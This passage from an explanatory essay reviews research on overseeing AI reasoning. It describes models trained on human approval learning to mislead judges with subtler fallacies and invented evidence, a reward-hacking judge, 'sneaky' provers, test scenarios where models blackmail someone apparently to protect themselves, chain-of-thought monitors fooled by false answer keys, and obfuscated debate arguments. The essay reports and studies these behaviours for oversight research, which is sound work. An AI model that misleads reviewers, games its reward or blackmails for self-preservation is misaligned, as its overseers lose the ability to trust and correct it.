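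Newer models also give fewer wrong answers, so it is more reasonable to trust them. That trust may serve people who only want the right answer, but it could make weak reasoning harder for an overseer to catch, because accepting a poor argument does no visible harm when the answer is correct.

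## How training on human approval changes which flaws remain

When developers train a model on readers' approval, its reward falls only for flaws that readers catch, so those flaws should become rarer. The flaws left in the trained model's reasoning are therefore likely to be ones its readers often miss.

### What survives a review

In Park and colleagues' experiment with planted flaws, readers missed about 31% of contradictions and 61% of omissions. Suppose similar readers review 200 flawed explanations, 100 with a contradiction and 100 with a missing step, and developers discard every explanation a reader flags.

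| | Contradictions left | Omissions left | Omissions as a share of flaws | Share of flaws the next reader would catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 100 | 100 | 50% | 54% |
| After one review | 31 | 61 | 66% | 49% |
| After two reviews | 10 | 37 | 79% | 45% |

Each review roughly doubles the ratio of omissions to contradictions, because readers miss omissions about twice as often. Only 47 of the 200 flaws remain after two reviews, but each new reader catches a smaller share of the remaining flaws than the one before.

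The table assumes that reviews are independent, meaning that the next reader is no more likely to miss a flaw because the first reader missed it. In practice, some omissions are harder to notice than others. Suppose readers miss 90% of the harder half and 32% of the easier half, which still averages 61%. The first review again leaves 61 omissions, but 45 of them are from the harder half, so a second reader would catch only about 25% of the 61 instead of 39%.

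Reviewers with similar backgrounds are especially likely to miss the same flaws. They can fill in a missing step from the same knowledge, or accept a conclusion because they all already agree with it. AI reviewers have this problem too. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had models from three companies judge wrong answers to school mathematics problems. If their misses had been independent, all three would have accepted about 497 of the answers, but all three accepted 581. In a similar test with faulty programs, three judges all accepted 16.4% of the programs, about 2.4 times the share that independence predicts.

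Unlike discarding answers, training changes how the model writes. A model that loses reward for contradictions might learn to reason better, which would remove omissions as well. Or it might learn to leave out the statement that exposed the contradiction. The calculation can't show which will happen.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

Developers usually train models on human approval through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and use its predictions to reward the first. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how this training affects the people who judge the answers.

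In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, who could read the passage, had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. The researchers trained the model in two ways, basing rewards either on ratings of similar arguments or on chatbot users' general preferences.

In the other task, a model wrote programs. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The reward only imitated human approval. A program earned it by passing the two simplest tests available, because people in a pilot study had typically run two or three simple tests.

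| Training reward | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | All judgments mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, chatbot preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. On the questions, people's approval of all answers rose by only 6.0 and 9.4 points, much less than their approval of wrong answers. People had therefore become more likely to approve answers and worse at telling right ones from wrong ones. When the models had been trained on ratings of arguments, people judged the answers less accurately than chance.

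The flaws changed much as one would expect from the miss rates. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent, and one argument began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent, their causal fallacies were subtler, and their invented evidence was more convincing. The trained model's programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the errors that the students looked for first. In one pair of faulty programs, the student's own tests caught only the untrained model's program, even though it passed 58.3% of the full set of tests and the trained model's passed 26.8%. But these are examples, and Wen and colleagues did not count how often each kind of flaw occurred in the arguments.

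### How well the result has held up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the training code for the question task. The code cut each story to about a tenth of the average length, and GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the shortened examples as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward model received no part of the stories. The model being trained therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and could increase its reward only by making its answers more convincing.

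Chandna and colleagues repeated the training on chatbot preferences with full stories, a newer model and a prompt to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The shortened stories therefore don't explain the whole difference.

In a reply printed with the critique, Wen and colleagues say that cutting long texts is common in training, and that withholding the story imitates overseers who have no time to check it. That fairly describes some oversight, but the original paper did not mention either feature and presented its set-up as ordinary practice. The question-answering results are better evidence about training in which neither the model nor its judge can check the answer than about RLHF in general. The programming result looks more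 reliable. Training cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

They did not repeat the human study, so it is unclear how convincing people would find the 28% of answers that were still wrong. If people accepted 70% of them, as they did after the original training, about 20 answers in every 100 would be both wrong and approved. Before training, 51 answers in every 100 were wrong and people accepted 47% of those, which gives about 24. Training could therefore make each remaining error more convincing and still reduce the number of errors that people accept.

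Zhou reproduced the original pattern with AI judges. He had a small model judge its own answers to school mathematics problems, rewarded it for the ones it approved, and kept it from reasoning at length. Its approval rate rose from 72% to 94% while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. The share of its wrong answers that it accepted rose from 65% to 91%, and judges from other companies also accepted more of them. When the model could reason at length and began with 84% accuracy, its approval rate ended only about nine points above its accuracy. As with the shortened stories, the worst results came when the model had little chance of being right.

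*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a stronger AI grader reduced the exploitation of grading errors but did not end it. Changing the procedure had a much larger effect in Zhou's experiments. The judge accepted 72% of wrong answers when the instructions only told it to recompute the answer, but 1% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the one it was shown. However, this judge could solve 93% of the problems alone. A small judge of programs, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, did slightly worse when it had to write its solution first. Overseers who can't solve the problem may also gain nothing from this procedure.

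### Rewarding answers that are correct and easy to check

Rewarding models directly for correctness avoids some of these problems. When Wen and colleagues did this as a comparison, accuracy rose, and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than under the other rewards. But a model can learn to give right answers without learning to give reasons that people can check. The explanations from this training were generally unconvincing on the question task, and people often said they were unsure.

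Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to train for both. They gave a model from the GPT-4 family school mathematics problems and had a much smaller model, the checker, estimate whether each solution was correct. The large model earned reward for solutions that the checker rated as likely to be correct. In its helpful role, those solutions had to be correct, and in its "sneaky" role, they had to be incorrect. In each new round, the researchers trained a fresh checker on solutions from the earlier rounds, so that it learned to reject the kinds of incorrect solutions that earlier checkers had accepted.

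People then had 45 seconds to judge each solution. Over the rounds, they became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and were correct much more often. Training on correctness alone made solutions correct even more often, but they grew long and hard to judge, and eventually became largely unintelligible.

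The sneaky solutions also went from containing several obvious mistakes to containing a single subtle one, such as translating words into the wrong equation, and people caught fewer of the later solutions. The study had design flaws, but this is the result the selection effect would produce in a model rewarded for errors that a checker misses.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the model only for convincing the checker. With weak checkers, the model's accuracy fell below 20%, and people's ability to judge the solutions did not improve significantly, although this test had design flaws too. The main result therefore shows only that training a model to convince a weaker judge can make the model easier to oversee when an answer key also rewards it for being right.

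The need for an answer key is a severe limit for most oversight, because developers rarely have one for the questions on which they most need help. The key also covered only final answers, so a right answer with a faulty step would count as correct unless the checker objected. A follow-up, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), uses one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution so that a checker can follow it. This made solutions easier to check without lowering accuracy. The paper left tests with people for later work.

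### When the work is safety research

Some developers hope to have AI agents do much of the research needed to make later AI systems safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, published by AISI researchers in May 2026, argues that this could produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment even if no agent tries to sabotage the work. Much of the research consists of judgments with no clear test, such as how well an honesty evaluation predicts a model's behaviour in use. The paper's central argument is that if people make systematic errors in these judgments, training agents on their approval will have a selection effect, leaving the errors that people don't notice.

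The premise about human judgment is well supported. Most reviewers of the planted migraine paper failed to report that its results did not support its conclusions, even though they were judging a familiar kind of study. The premise about training is sound if it means that hard-to-detect errors will make up a larger share of the remaining errors, because those are the ones that tend to survive review. This does not mean there will be more errors overall, and the paper says only that there could be.

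The paper also warns that AI errors may not resemble human ones, so reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. The evidence is mixed. The mathematicians who refereed AI proofs still found many of the errors although the AI's habits were unfamiliar, and odd mistakes can be easier to spot than ordinary ones.

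Future arguments may also be too difficult for people to follow. Kirchner and colleagues found that training can lead a model to write unintelligible solutions even to school mathematics problems, though their main experiment shows that developers can train a model to write clearer solutions when they have an answer key.

The premise about shared errors may matter most. Suppose ten research papers each support the conclusion that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten rely on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all are wrong if it is false, the chance is at least 5%. Agents built from the same model are likely to share assumptions, and Zhou's judges shared errors even though different companies had built them. An overseer who checks the ten papers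 one at a time could find each reasonable and still be far too confident in the conclusion.

The best reply is that approval need not be the only reward or the only protection. Agents can also train on work with checkable results, such as code, proofs and predictions of experiments, and may carry good habits over to other work. People who know that AI research is unreliable can also give it less weight, in which case the main harm would be slower progress rather than false confidence. The paper's answer to the first point is that nobody can confirm that good habits have carried over to a task unless they can judge work on that task. The second point is stronger, but people would need to know roughly how much to discount the work, and they would probably base that on how often reviewers catch errors.

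### What planted errors can predict

Tests with planted errors measure how often readers catch each flaw, but which flaws training rewards also depends on how often the model produces them. Training can't reinforce a flaw the model never produces, even if readers always miss it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested this by training a small model against AI judges that accepted certain kinds of worthless answer. They multiplied how often the model gave each kind by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where the model learned to exploit the judge, the kind with the highest product took hold first. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the right kind in only six. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly suggests that a model did not exploit some planted grading biases because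 it rarely behaved in the way they rewarded.

Suppose a model contradicts itself in 10% of its answers and leaves out a crucial step in 4%. With the miss rates above, readers would approve contradictions in 3.1% of all its answers and omissions in 2.4%. Contradictions would therefore earn more reward at first, even though readers miss omissions about twice as often. Omissions could later overtake them. In several of Lyu and colleagues' runs, a flaw that the judge accepted more often eventually replaced the one that had become common first.

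Planted errors can therefore help developers guess which flaws will spread, if they also know how often the model makes each one. But the rates at which overseers catch planted errors probably overestimate how many of a trained model's flaws they will catch, when similar people supplied the approval used in training. In the first table, the share of flaws that a reader catches falls from 54% to 45% after two reviews, even though omissions get no harder to spot. In a real model, omissions would probably get harder to spot as well.

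A better test would use the trained model's own errors, as Wen and colleagues did. It would mix them with sound answers and use judges whose approval wasn't used in training. To measure inference gaps, researchers would also need to know whether the reasons support each conclusion, which an answer key doesn't show. Experts would have to judge this, and even mathematicians disagreed about "The Gap".

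## What people can learn from reading a model's reasoning trace

Developers continue to oversee a model after training by watching what it does in use. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a person or another AI model reads reasoning traces to flag signs of bad reasoning or bad intent, such as a plan to trick a user into handing over control of a computer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) gives the main reason to expect this to work. On a hard enough task, a model can succeed only by writing out its reasoning, so a harmful plan that takes a lot of reasoning should appear in the trace.

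Someone reading a reasoning trace can ask whether the answer follows from the text, or whether the text produced the answer. The first question matters most when an overseer is deciding whether to accept a medical recommendation, and the second when the overseer is looking for a hidden motive behind it. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that people can sometimes follow a trace as a series of logical steps to the answer, even though it does not faithfully explain the model's computation.

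### Guessing which sentence mattered

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in a trace influenced later ones. They had two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, solve 15 school mathematics problems. They then picked a target sentence from a trace, deleted one earlier sentence, kept the others, and had the model write the target again. The model ran without randomness, so only the deletion could change the result. If the new sentence had a clearly different meaning, the original depended on the deleted one.

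In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints, three times a week, and the model has to find his weekly total. The trace went roughly like this, with letters marking the four sentences that participants could choose from:

- A: Okay, James is doing sprints.
- B: He runs three sprints three times a week, and each is 60 metres.
- I need the total for the week.
- C: Let me break this down step by step.
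- D: First, let me understand the components.
- He does three sprints a session, three times a week.
- Target: Each sprint is 60 metres.

Participants had to choose the sentence whose removal would change the target. As a hint, they saw that the model would otherwise have begun its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find".

The correct answer is C, although B looks like the natural choice because it contains the 60 metres. When the researchers deleted B, the model still went on to state the length of a sprint, presumably because the problem included it. When they deleted C, the model started to plan a calculation instead.

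Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree answered 50 such questions and got 29% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The best participant got 48%. People who took longer did no better, and neither did those with a background in science or technology.

People got 37.8% right on DeepSeek-R1's traces but only 20.9% on Qwen3's, which is worse than guessing. Their intuitions about Qwen3's traces apparently led them to the wrong sentences. But there were only about 25 questions per model, so the difference between the models may come from the particular questions.

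Pooling the answers helped a little. The paper's abstract reports that the majority was right on 42% of the questions with high agreement, but the main text gives 40%. The correct figure must be 40%, or 10 questions, because there were 25 such questions and 42% of 25 is 10.5. Across all 50 questions, the most popular answer was also right 40% of the time. Guessing would get 20 or more of the 50 right less than 2% of the time, so the group did better than chance, but its most popular answer was still usually wrong.

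### Whether deleting a sentence is a fair test

Deleting a sentence may not reveal its influence if the same information appears elsewhere. If two witnesses give a detective the same address, removing either witness won't change where the detective goes, even if the detective relied on both. Similarly, the model may have used sentence B when it was present and the problem's wording when B was deleted.

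The test can also pick up influences that have little to do with the argument. In another trace, the model worked out that 16 glasses would cost $64 and then wrote, "Wait, is that right?" This question depended on the trace's opening words, "Okay, let's see." Without them, the model went straight to stating the total cost. Most participants thought the question depended on an earlier calculation of the discounted price. This odd fact about the model may be important, but a reader could miss it and still understand the arithmetic.

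Levy and colleagues also measured changes in the next sentence, but overseers usually care more about the answer. In the sprint problem, the model could reach 540 metres whether it listed the facts first or planned the calculation first.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) describes a more thorough test. Models often restate a deleted idea later, so the researchers had the model rewrite everything after the deletion many times, then compared its decisions when the idea did not return with its decisions when the idea was present. They also found that inserting handwritten sentences affected a model's decisions much less than inserting sentences with the same meaning that the model had produced at that point. Tests that rely on artificial edits can therefore underestimate how much a trace influences a model's decisions.

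Macar and colleagues applied their method to test scenarios in which models blackmail someone, apparently to protect themselves. Some traces contained statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". These statements were easy to remove and had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail, although they look like the motive. Sentences that set out a plan were harder to remove and had more effect. By this test, an overseer who took the statement about survival as the cause of the blackmail would probably have been wrong.

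People may therefore be poor at identifying causes whichever test researchers use, but Levy and colleagues' 29% is not a precise measure of how poor. The study also did not compare model traces with human writing. People might find it just as hard to predict how deleting "Okay, let's see" would change what another person wrote next.

People can evidently do much better at checking an argument than at working out how a model produced it. Someone can see that 3 × 3 × 60 is 540 without knowing which sentence prompted which. The 29% doesn't show that people can't judge validity, because nobody in the study had to say whether an answer followed from the reasoning, and the models had solved all of the problems correctly. The students in Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues' experiment found the faulty step in similar problems 66% to 85% of the time.

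### An influence with no single location

Sometimes the problem isn't in any single sentence of the trace. Macar and colleagues took 40 multiple-choice problems on which a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, made a model more likely to choose a wrong answer. For each problem, they found a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the problem, gave the model the first part of that trace, and let it continue.

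The model chose the hinted answer more often as researchers included more of the trace. The rise was usually gradual, with no jump at any one sentence. The model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen a hint, which suggests that it reconsidered less.

A reader looking for the point where the reasoning in such a trace goes wrong may find only slightly one-sided choices about which facts to mention and which doubts to raise. The reader could still notice that the reasons are too weak for the answer, but only by thinking about what the trace leaves out.

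### Scores for readable traces

Emmons and colleagues propose two scores, each from 0 to 4, to track whether people can still monitor a model by reading its traces. Legibility measures whether a person can follow the text. Coverage measures whether the trace contains all the reasoning the user would need to reach the model's answer without adding any difficult steps. An AI model assigns both scores. Five models averaged 97% to almost 100% of the maximum for legibility and 95% to 99% for coverage on very hard questions that they had answered correctly.

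These scores are useful for detecting whether models are drifting into private shorthand or no longer writing out their reasoning, but they don't show whether the reasoning is good. Emmons and colleagues say that the scores measure neither faithfulness nor whether the trace agrees with the answer. A confused trace can be perfectly legible, and a trace that contradicts the answer can get full marks for coverage if it contains the reasoning for that answer somewhere. A model that says it picked a multiple-choice option at random also gets full marks for coverage, even though it gives no reason for its choice, because the trace leaves nothing out.

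Coverage comes closest to detecting inference gaps, because a missing step should lower the score. Emmons and colleagues checked that the AI grader gave lower scores when they deleted paragraphs or an important step. But in Park and colleagues' experiment, a model asked to look for errors flagged only 31% of missing steps, so the grader may overlook some subtler gaps. The scores also exclude wrong answers, where bad inferences are probably more common.

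A readable trace may not encourage people to check it. Lim and colleagues report that participants showed high trust and little willingness to verify the answer with some of the formats they preferred.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, want developers to publish a broader set of measures for each new model. They recommend five:

- whether qualified outsiders can see the raw traces and relevant details of the model's design;
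- how easily people can read the traces, on a similar scale from 0 to 4;
- how the model does on several tests of faithfulness;
- what share of harmful behaviour escapes the monitoring system;
- how much better a monitor does with the trace than with the model's actions alone.

None of the five measures directly tests whether a model's conclusions follow from its reasoning. Davies and Bearman found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all fully reported the last one but only partly reported the other four.

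The last measure matters because a monitor can succeed without learning anything from the trace. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 judge whether an expert's supposed endorsement had changed another model's answers. GPT-5.4 was right in all 22 cases. But it also had the correct answers, and the other model's answers were wrong whenever they had changed and right otherwise. GPT-5.4 could therefore have got the same score by comparing answers and ignoring the traces.

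Traces may also be becoming less informative. Davies and Bearman cite OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was substantially harder to monitor through its traces than earlier models, and that it could do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. In a report on another incident, OpenAI printed plain-language translations beside its agents' traces. An overseer who needs a translation has to trust that it doesn't add a step missing from the trace or omit a doubt expressed there.

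### How far people and AI monitors agree

Few developers could have people read every trace, so AI models do most of the monitoring. Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, compared an AI monitor with a human reader on 120 traces. Both judged whether the trace showed that a particular detail in the prompt had influenced the answer. They agreed on 88.3% of the traces. If each had said "yes" as often as it actually did, but at random, they would have agreed on about 57%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.73.

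Only one person labelled the traces. Most of the 14 disagreements involved a trace that discussed the detail and then dismissed it, which the monitor tended to count as influence and the person did not. Agreement also doesn't mean that both were right about the cause, because a trace may not reveal what changed the model's behaviour. The researchers chose only cases where the behaviour had changed, yet in 76 of the 120 the person and the monitor both found no sign of influence in the trace. This is not a typical rate, because the researchers deliberately included many traces that the monitor had passed.

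Agreement was much lower when Li and colleagues asked whether analyses of computer code were correct. Two people's labels agreed moderately (κ = 0.56), but labels from a jury of three OpenAI models barely agreed with either person's (κ about 0.15). The jury was given the code, the trace, the answer and a reference answer, but it labelled only four of 34 incorrect analyses by three models as incorrect. It labelled the rest as correct or partly correct.

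One of these analyses concerned a program that measures a text, reserves enough memory for two copies and then makes the copies. A special character marks where the text ends. The analysis claimed that an extra end marker inside the text would make the program underestimate its length, so the copies would overflow the memory. But copying stops at the same marker as measuring, so the copies can't be longer than the measured length. All three jurors accepted the analysis, and both people rejected it.

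The two studies used different monitors and material, so the contrast is only suggestive. But an AI monitor would plausibly match a person more closely at finding a stated influence than at judging whether a technical inference holds.

People also disagree about where reasoning goes wrong. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 AI solutions to very hard physics questions, without planting any errors. Physicists labelled 174 of them, and two AI models separately debated all of them. The physicists' labels and the debate's verdicts matched on whether a solution contained an error 79.3% of the time, but when both identified a first faulty step, it was the same step only 51.4% of the time. In a small pilot, physicists agreed with one another on the exact step 43.4% of the time. An overseer should therefore treat the step a monitor identifies as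 a place to start reading.

### Why most alarms can be false

In the first section's example, where 1% of traces had a flaw, most of the reader's flags were false alarms. Suppose instead that 5% of 2,000 traces contain a flaw, and that a reader catches 69% of those and wrongly flags 15.5% of sound ones, as Park and colleagues' readers did with contradictions. The reader would catch 69 of the 100 flawed traces and flag about 295 of the 1,900 sound ones:

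share of alarms that are real = 69 / (69 + 294.5) ≈ 19%

A flagged trace is still almost four times as likely to be flawed as an average one, so the flags are informative. But someone has to examine about 364 flagged traces to find 69 flawed ones, and readers miss another 31. If all the flaws were missing steps, which Park and colleagues' readers caught 39.4% of the time, only about 12% of flagged traces would be flawed.

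Reducing false alarms improves these figures much more than catching more flaws does. If a reader caught every flaw but still flagged 15.5% of sound traces, only about 25% of the alarms would be correct. If the reader still caught 69% of flaws but flagged only 3.6% of sound traces, half of the alarms would be correct.

If one trace in 10,000 described deliberate sabotage and the reader's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, only about one alarm in 2,250 would be real.

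A second reader could check the traces that the first reader flags. If both readers had the same error rates and made independent errors, about 51% of the traces they both flagged would be flawed. But they would both flag only 48 of the 100 flawed traces.

### Dividing the work

An AI monitor with few false alarms is better suited than a person to reading every trace first. The best of the eight monitors that Yeadon and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5, caught 72.6% of the flawed physics solutions and wrongly flagged 3.9% of the sound ones. If it did equally well on the 2,000 traces, it would flag about 147 of them, and about half of those would be flawed. People would then have far less to read and would not have to stay alert through hundreds of sound traces.

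Suppose a person with the same rates as before then checked those 147. If the person's errors were independent of the monitor's, about 50 real flaws and 11 or 12 false alarms would remain, so about 81% of the final alarms would be real. Together they would miss half of the original flaws, compared with 31% if the person read everything without the monitor. The calculation combines results from physics and moral arguments, so it only illustrates the trade-off.

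The choice of monitor matters a lot. DeepSeek V4 Flash caught 97.2% of the flawed solutions but also flagged 92.2% of the sound ones, so people would still have to read almost every solution.

When Yeadon and colleagues gave the monitors the correct answer, the monitors caught many more of the solutions that ended in a wrong one. They did no better on the 24 solutions that reached the right answer with an error along the way. This suggests that the monitors were mainly comparing answers. However, only two of those errors seriously undermined the argument for the answer, so these solutions provide little evidence about whether monitors can catch serious inference gaps.

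The researchers then told the monitors that a solution's wrong answer was correct. The monitors flagged 66 percentage points fewer of these flawed solutions than when they had the true answer. Fable 5 had flagged 83% of them when given no answer, but only 19% when told the wrong answer was right. In 177 cases where a monitor had found the exact error unaided, it now passed the solution 55% of the time.

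This resembles belief bias in people, who also object less to an argument when they accept its conclusion. Yeadon and colleagues point out that it can be rational, because a reliable answer key is good evidence about whether a solution contains an error. But an overseer who wants to know whether the reasoning holds should have the monitor judge it before seeing any answer key, and check the answer against the key separately.

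People should also read a random sample of the traces that the monitor passes. In the example, about 27 flawed traces would remain among 1,853, so a sample of 100 would contain only one or two, but it could show that the monitor was missing far more than expected. A direct test, where one is possible, is better than having a person or a monitor read the trace. Li and colleagues give the example of running a reported attack on a program to see whether it works.

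Missing steps are the hardest flaws to catch this way. Yeadon and colleagues did not count a plausible claim as an error just because its justification was incomplete, so Fable 5's score doesn't show how well it would find missing steps. At the rates in Park and colleagues' experiment, a model would flag 31 of 100 missing steps, and a person checking those would confirm only about 12. Giving the model definitions of the flaws raised the number flagged to 79, but the person would still confirm only about 31, so most of the steps still missed would be ones the person wrongly rejected.

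## Whether an AI critic or opponent helps people see the flaw

When a monitor flags a reasoning trace, a person still has to work out what, if anything, is wrong with it. An AI critic also states an objection. This could help most with missing steps, which readers would otherwise have to notice on their own. Someone who accepted the drug-trial summary's claim about the hospital's current treatment might see the gap once a critic wrote that nobody in the trial received that treatment.

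### Critics that state an objection

OpenAI researchers have tested AI critics with people, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises the results. Saunders and others (2022) found that critiques written by a model helped people find flaws in summaries, and McAleese and others (2024) found the same for computer code. But critics can describe problems that don't exist. Saunders and others also found that larger models were better critics but produced work that was harder to criticise, so it isn't obvious that critics will keep up with the models they check.

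These experiments are unusually relevant because people were looking for flaws. In most later research, they only had to choose an answer.

A critic can nearly always name a missing step, so the reader also has to judge whether that step matters.

Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps, but their judges were AI models, so their results may not apply to people. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and defended its solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct, either from the defence alone or with a critique from the same strong model, which was free to agree with the solution. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge couldn't do well by approving everything.

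| Strong model and judge | Task | Gain from the critic (points) | Judge checked the solution, no critic | Judge checked the solution, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
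| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected right ones about as often as before. The first judge's improvement fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions. The changes for the last two judges could easily be due to chance.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of merely summarising them. Both conditions held for the three pairs that improved and neither held for the other two, so the experiment can't show how much each condition matters.

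The judges that improved ended up within three points of their critics' accuracy. A judge could match that by copying a better critic. The high rates of checking are evidence against copying, but they cover only correct verdicts. The scores also don't show whether a judge accepted the critic's objection for a good reason or ignored it and worked out the answer independently.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Letting both sides reply to each other didn't measurably change the scores, and the judges that improved gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time with or without the replies. If this also holds for people, a single written objection could provide most of the benefit of a long debate with much less effort.

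### Debate and the assumption behind it

In debate, the second AI has to argue for the opposite answer, and a judge decides who is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The central assumption is that it is harder to tell a convincing lie than to refute one. If so, debaters trained to win should learn to be honest.

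*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how an AI critic could help a judge find a flaw. One AI writes a large change to a company's software, and a second AI looks for flaws in it. The critic claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI traces the calculation and defends each step. The critic then disputes what one step does, the first AI cites the documentation, and the critic replies that the company uses a different version of the software library. The judge then only has to look up the version number, without reading the rest of the code.

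The opponent would similarly have to find an inference gap, and the judge would have to understand the objection and see that the reply doesn't answer it. Mercier and Sperber's view that people are demanding about other people's arguments is some reason for optimism about the judge, but the opponent's part may be harder.

### Arguments that fail somewhere

In OpenAI experiments that Barnes and Christiano ran and described in *Debate update* (2020), people debated questions, many of them about physics, before human judges. Dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or arguments whose flaws were hard to find. For example, a debater could make a vague statement and later claim to have meant whatever was most convenient. When the debaters are AIs, developers can solve this problem by saving a copy of the debater when it makes the statement. The opponent can later question the copy,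 which doesn't know how the debate has gone since.

They had no solution for what they called obfuscated arguments. In these, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither can say which step is at fault. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that 91 is a prime number. If it weren't, it would have a factor between 2 and 9, so the debater argues:

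- No number from 2 to 5 divides 91.
- No number from 6 to 9 divides 91.
- So 91 is prime.

An honest opponent can show that an argument's conclusion is false without knowing which line is wrong. If 91 were prime, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. It leaves 64, so 91 is not prime, but this calculation doesn't reveal a factor. 91 is small enough that the opponent can try each possible factor and find that 7 divides it. The same test works for RSA-2048, a 617-digit number designed to be hard to factor, but trying each possible factor would take far too long. The opponent could then say only that at least one line must be wrong, without identifying it.

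Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge for long. The honest debater could explain that factors are very hard to find, so failing to find one proves little. But the obfuscated arguments they constructed about physics looked much more like honest ones. The flaw in those could be a false claim, as it is here, or a claim that didn't follow from the ones supporting it.

A dishonest debater builds such an argument from many claims, each probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. Each claim has to be substantial enough to support the answer if the judge accepts it. The finished argument probably contains a false claim that helps to prove the wrong answer, but the debater may not know which one it is.

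Checking a few steps of a long argument doesn't help much if a single mistake can invalidate it. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, all of them necessary, and one is wrong. A judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding it. Otherwise, the judge sees 20 correct steps and an opponent who insists there is a mistake somewhere, just as they would if the argument were sound. Random checks work much better when the conclusion still holds despite a few mistakes. If it failed only when at least 300 of the 1,000 steps were wrong, 20 random checks would find a wrong step in more than 99.9% of the arguments that failed.

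The debaters could write out every step for the judge, or an AI model trained to imitate the judge, to check. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a version a person can judge may be too long for the AI to produce, even if the AI's own calculation is short. Human experts face a similar difficulty. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident in far more answers than they could prove to a layperson in a reasonable time using steps the layperson could check.

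### An opponent who doesn't have to find the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a form of debate in which the opponent can defeat an obfuscated argument without locating the flaw. One AI, the prover, gives an answer and breaks the argument for it into smaller claims. Its opponent, the estimator, gives probabilities that the claims are true, separately and in combination. The prover then picks one claim and states whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. It breaks that claim into smaller ones, and the process repeats until the claims are simple enough for a person to judge. The prover gains reward if it was right about the direction of the error and loses reward if it was wrong, in proportion to the size of the estimator's error.

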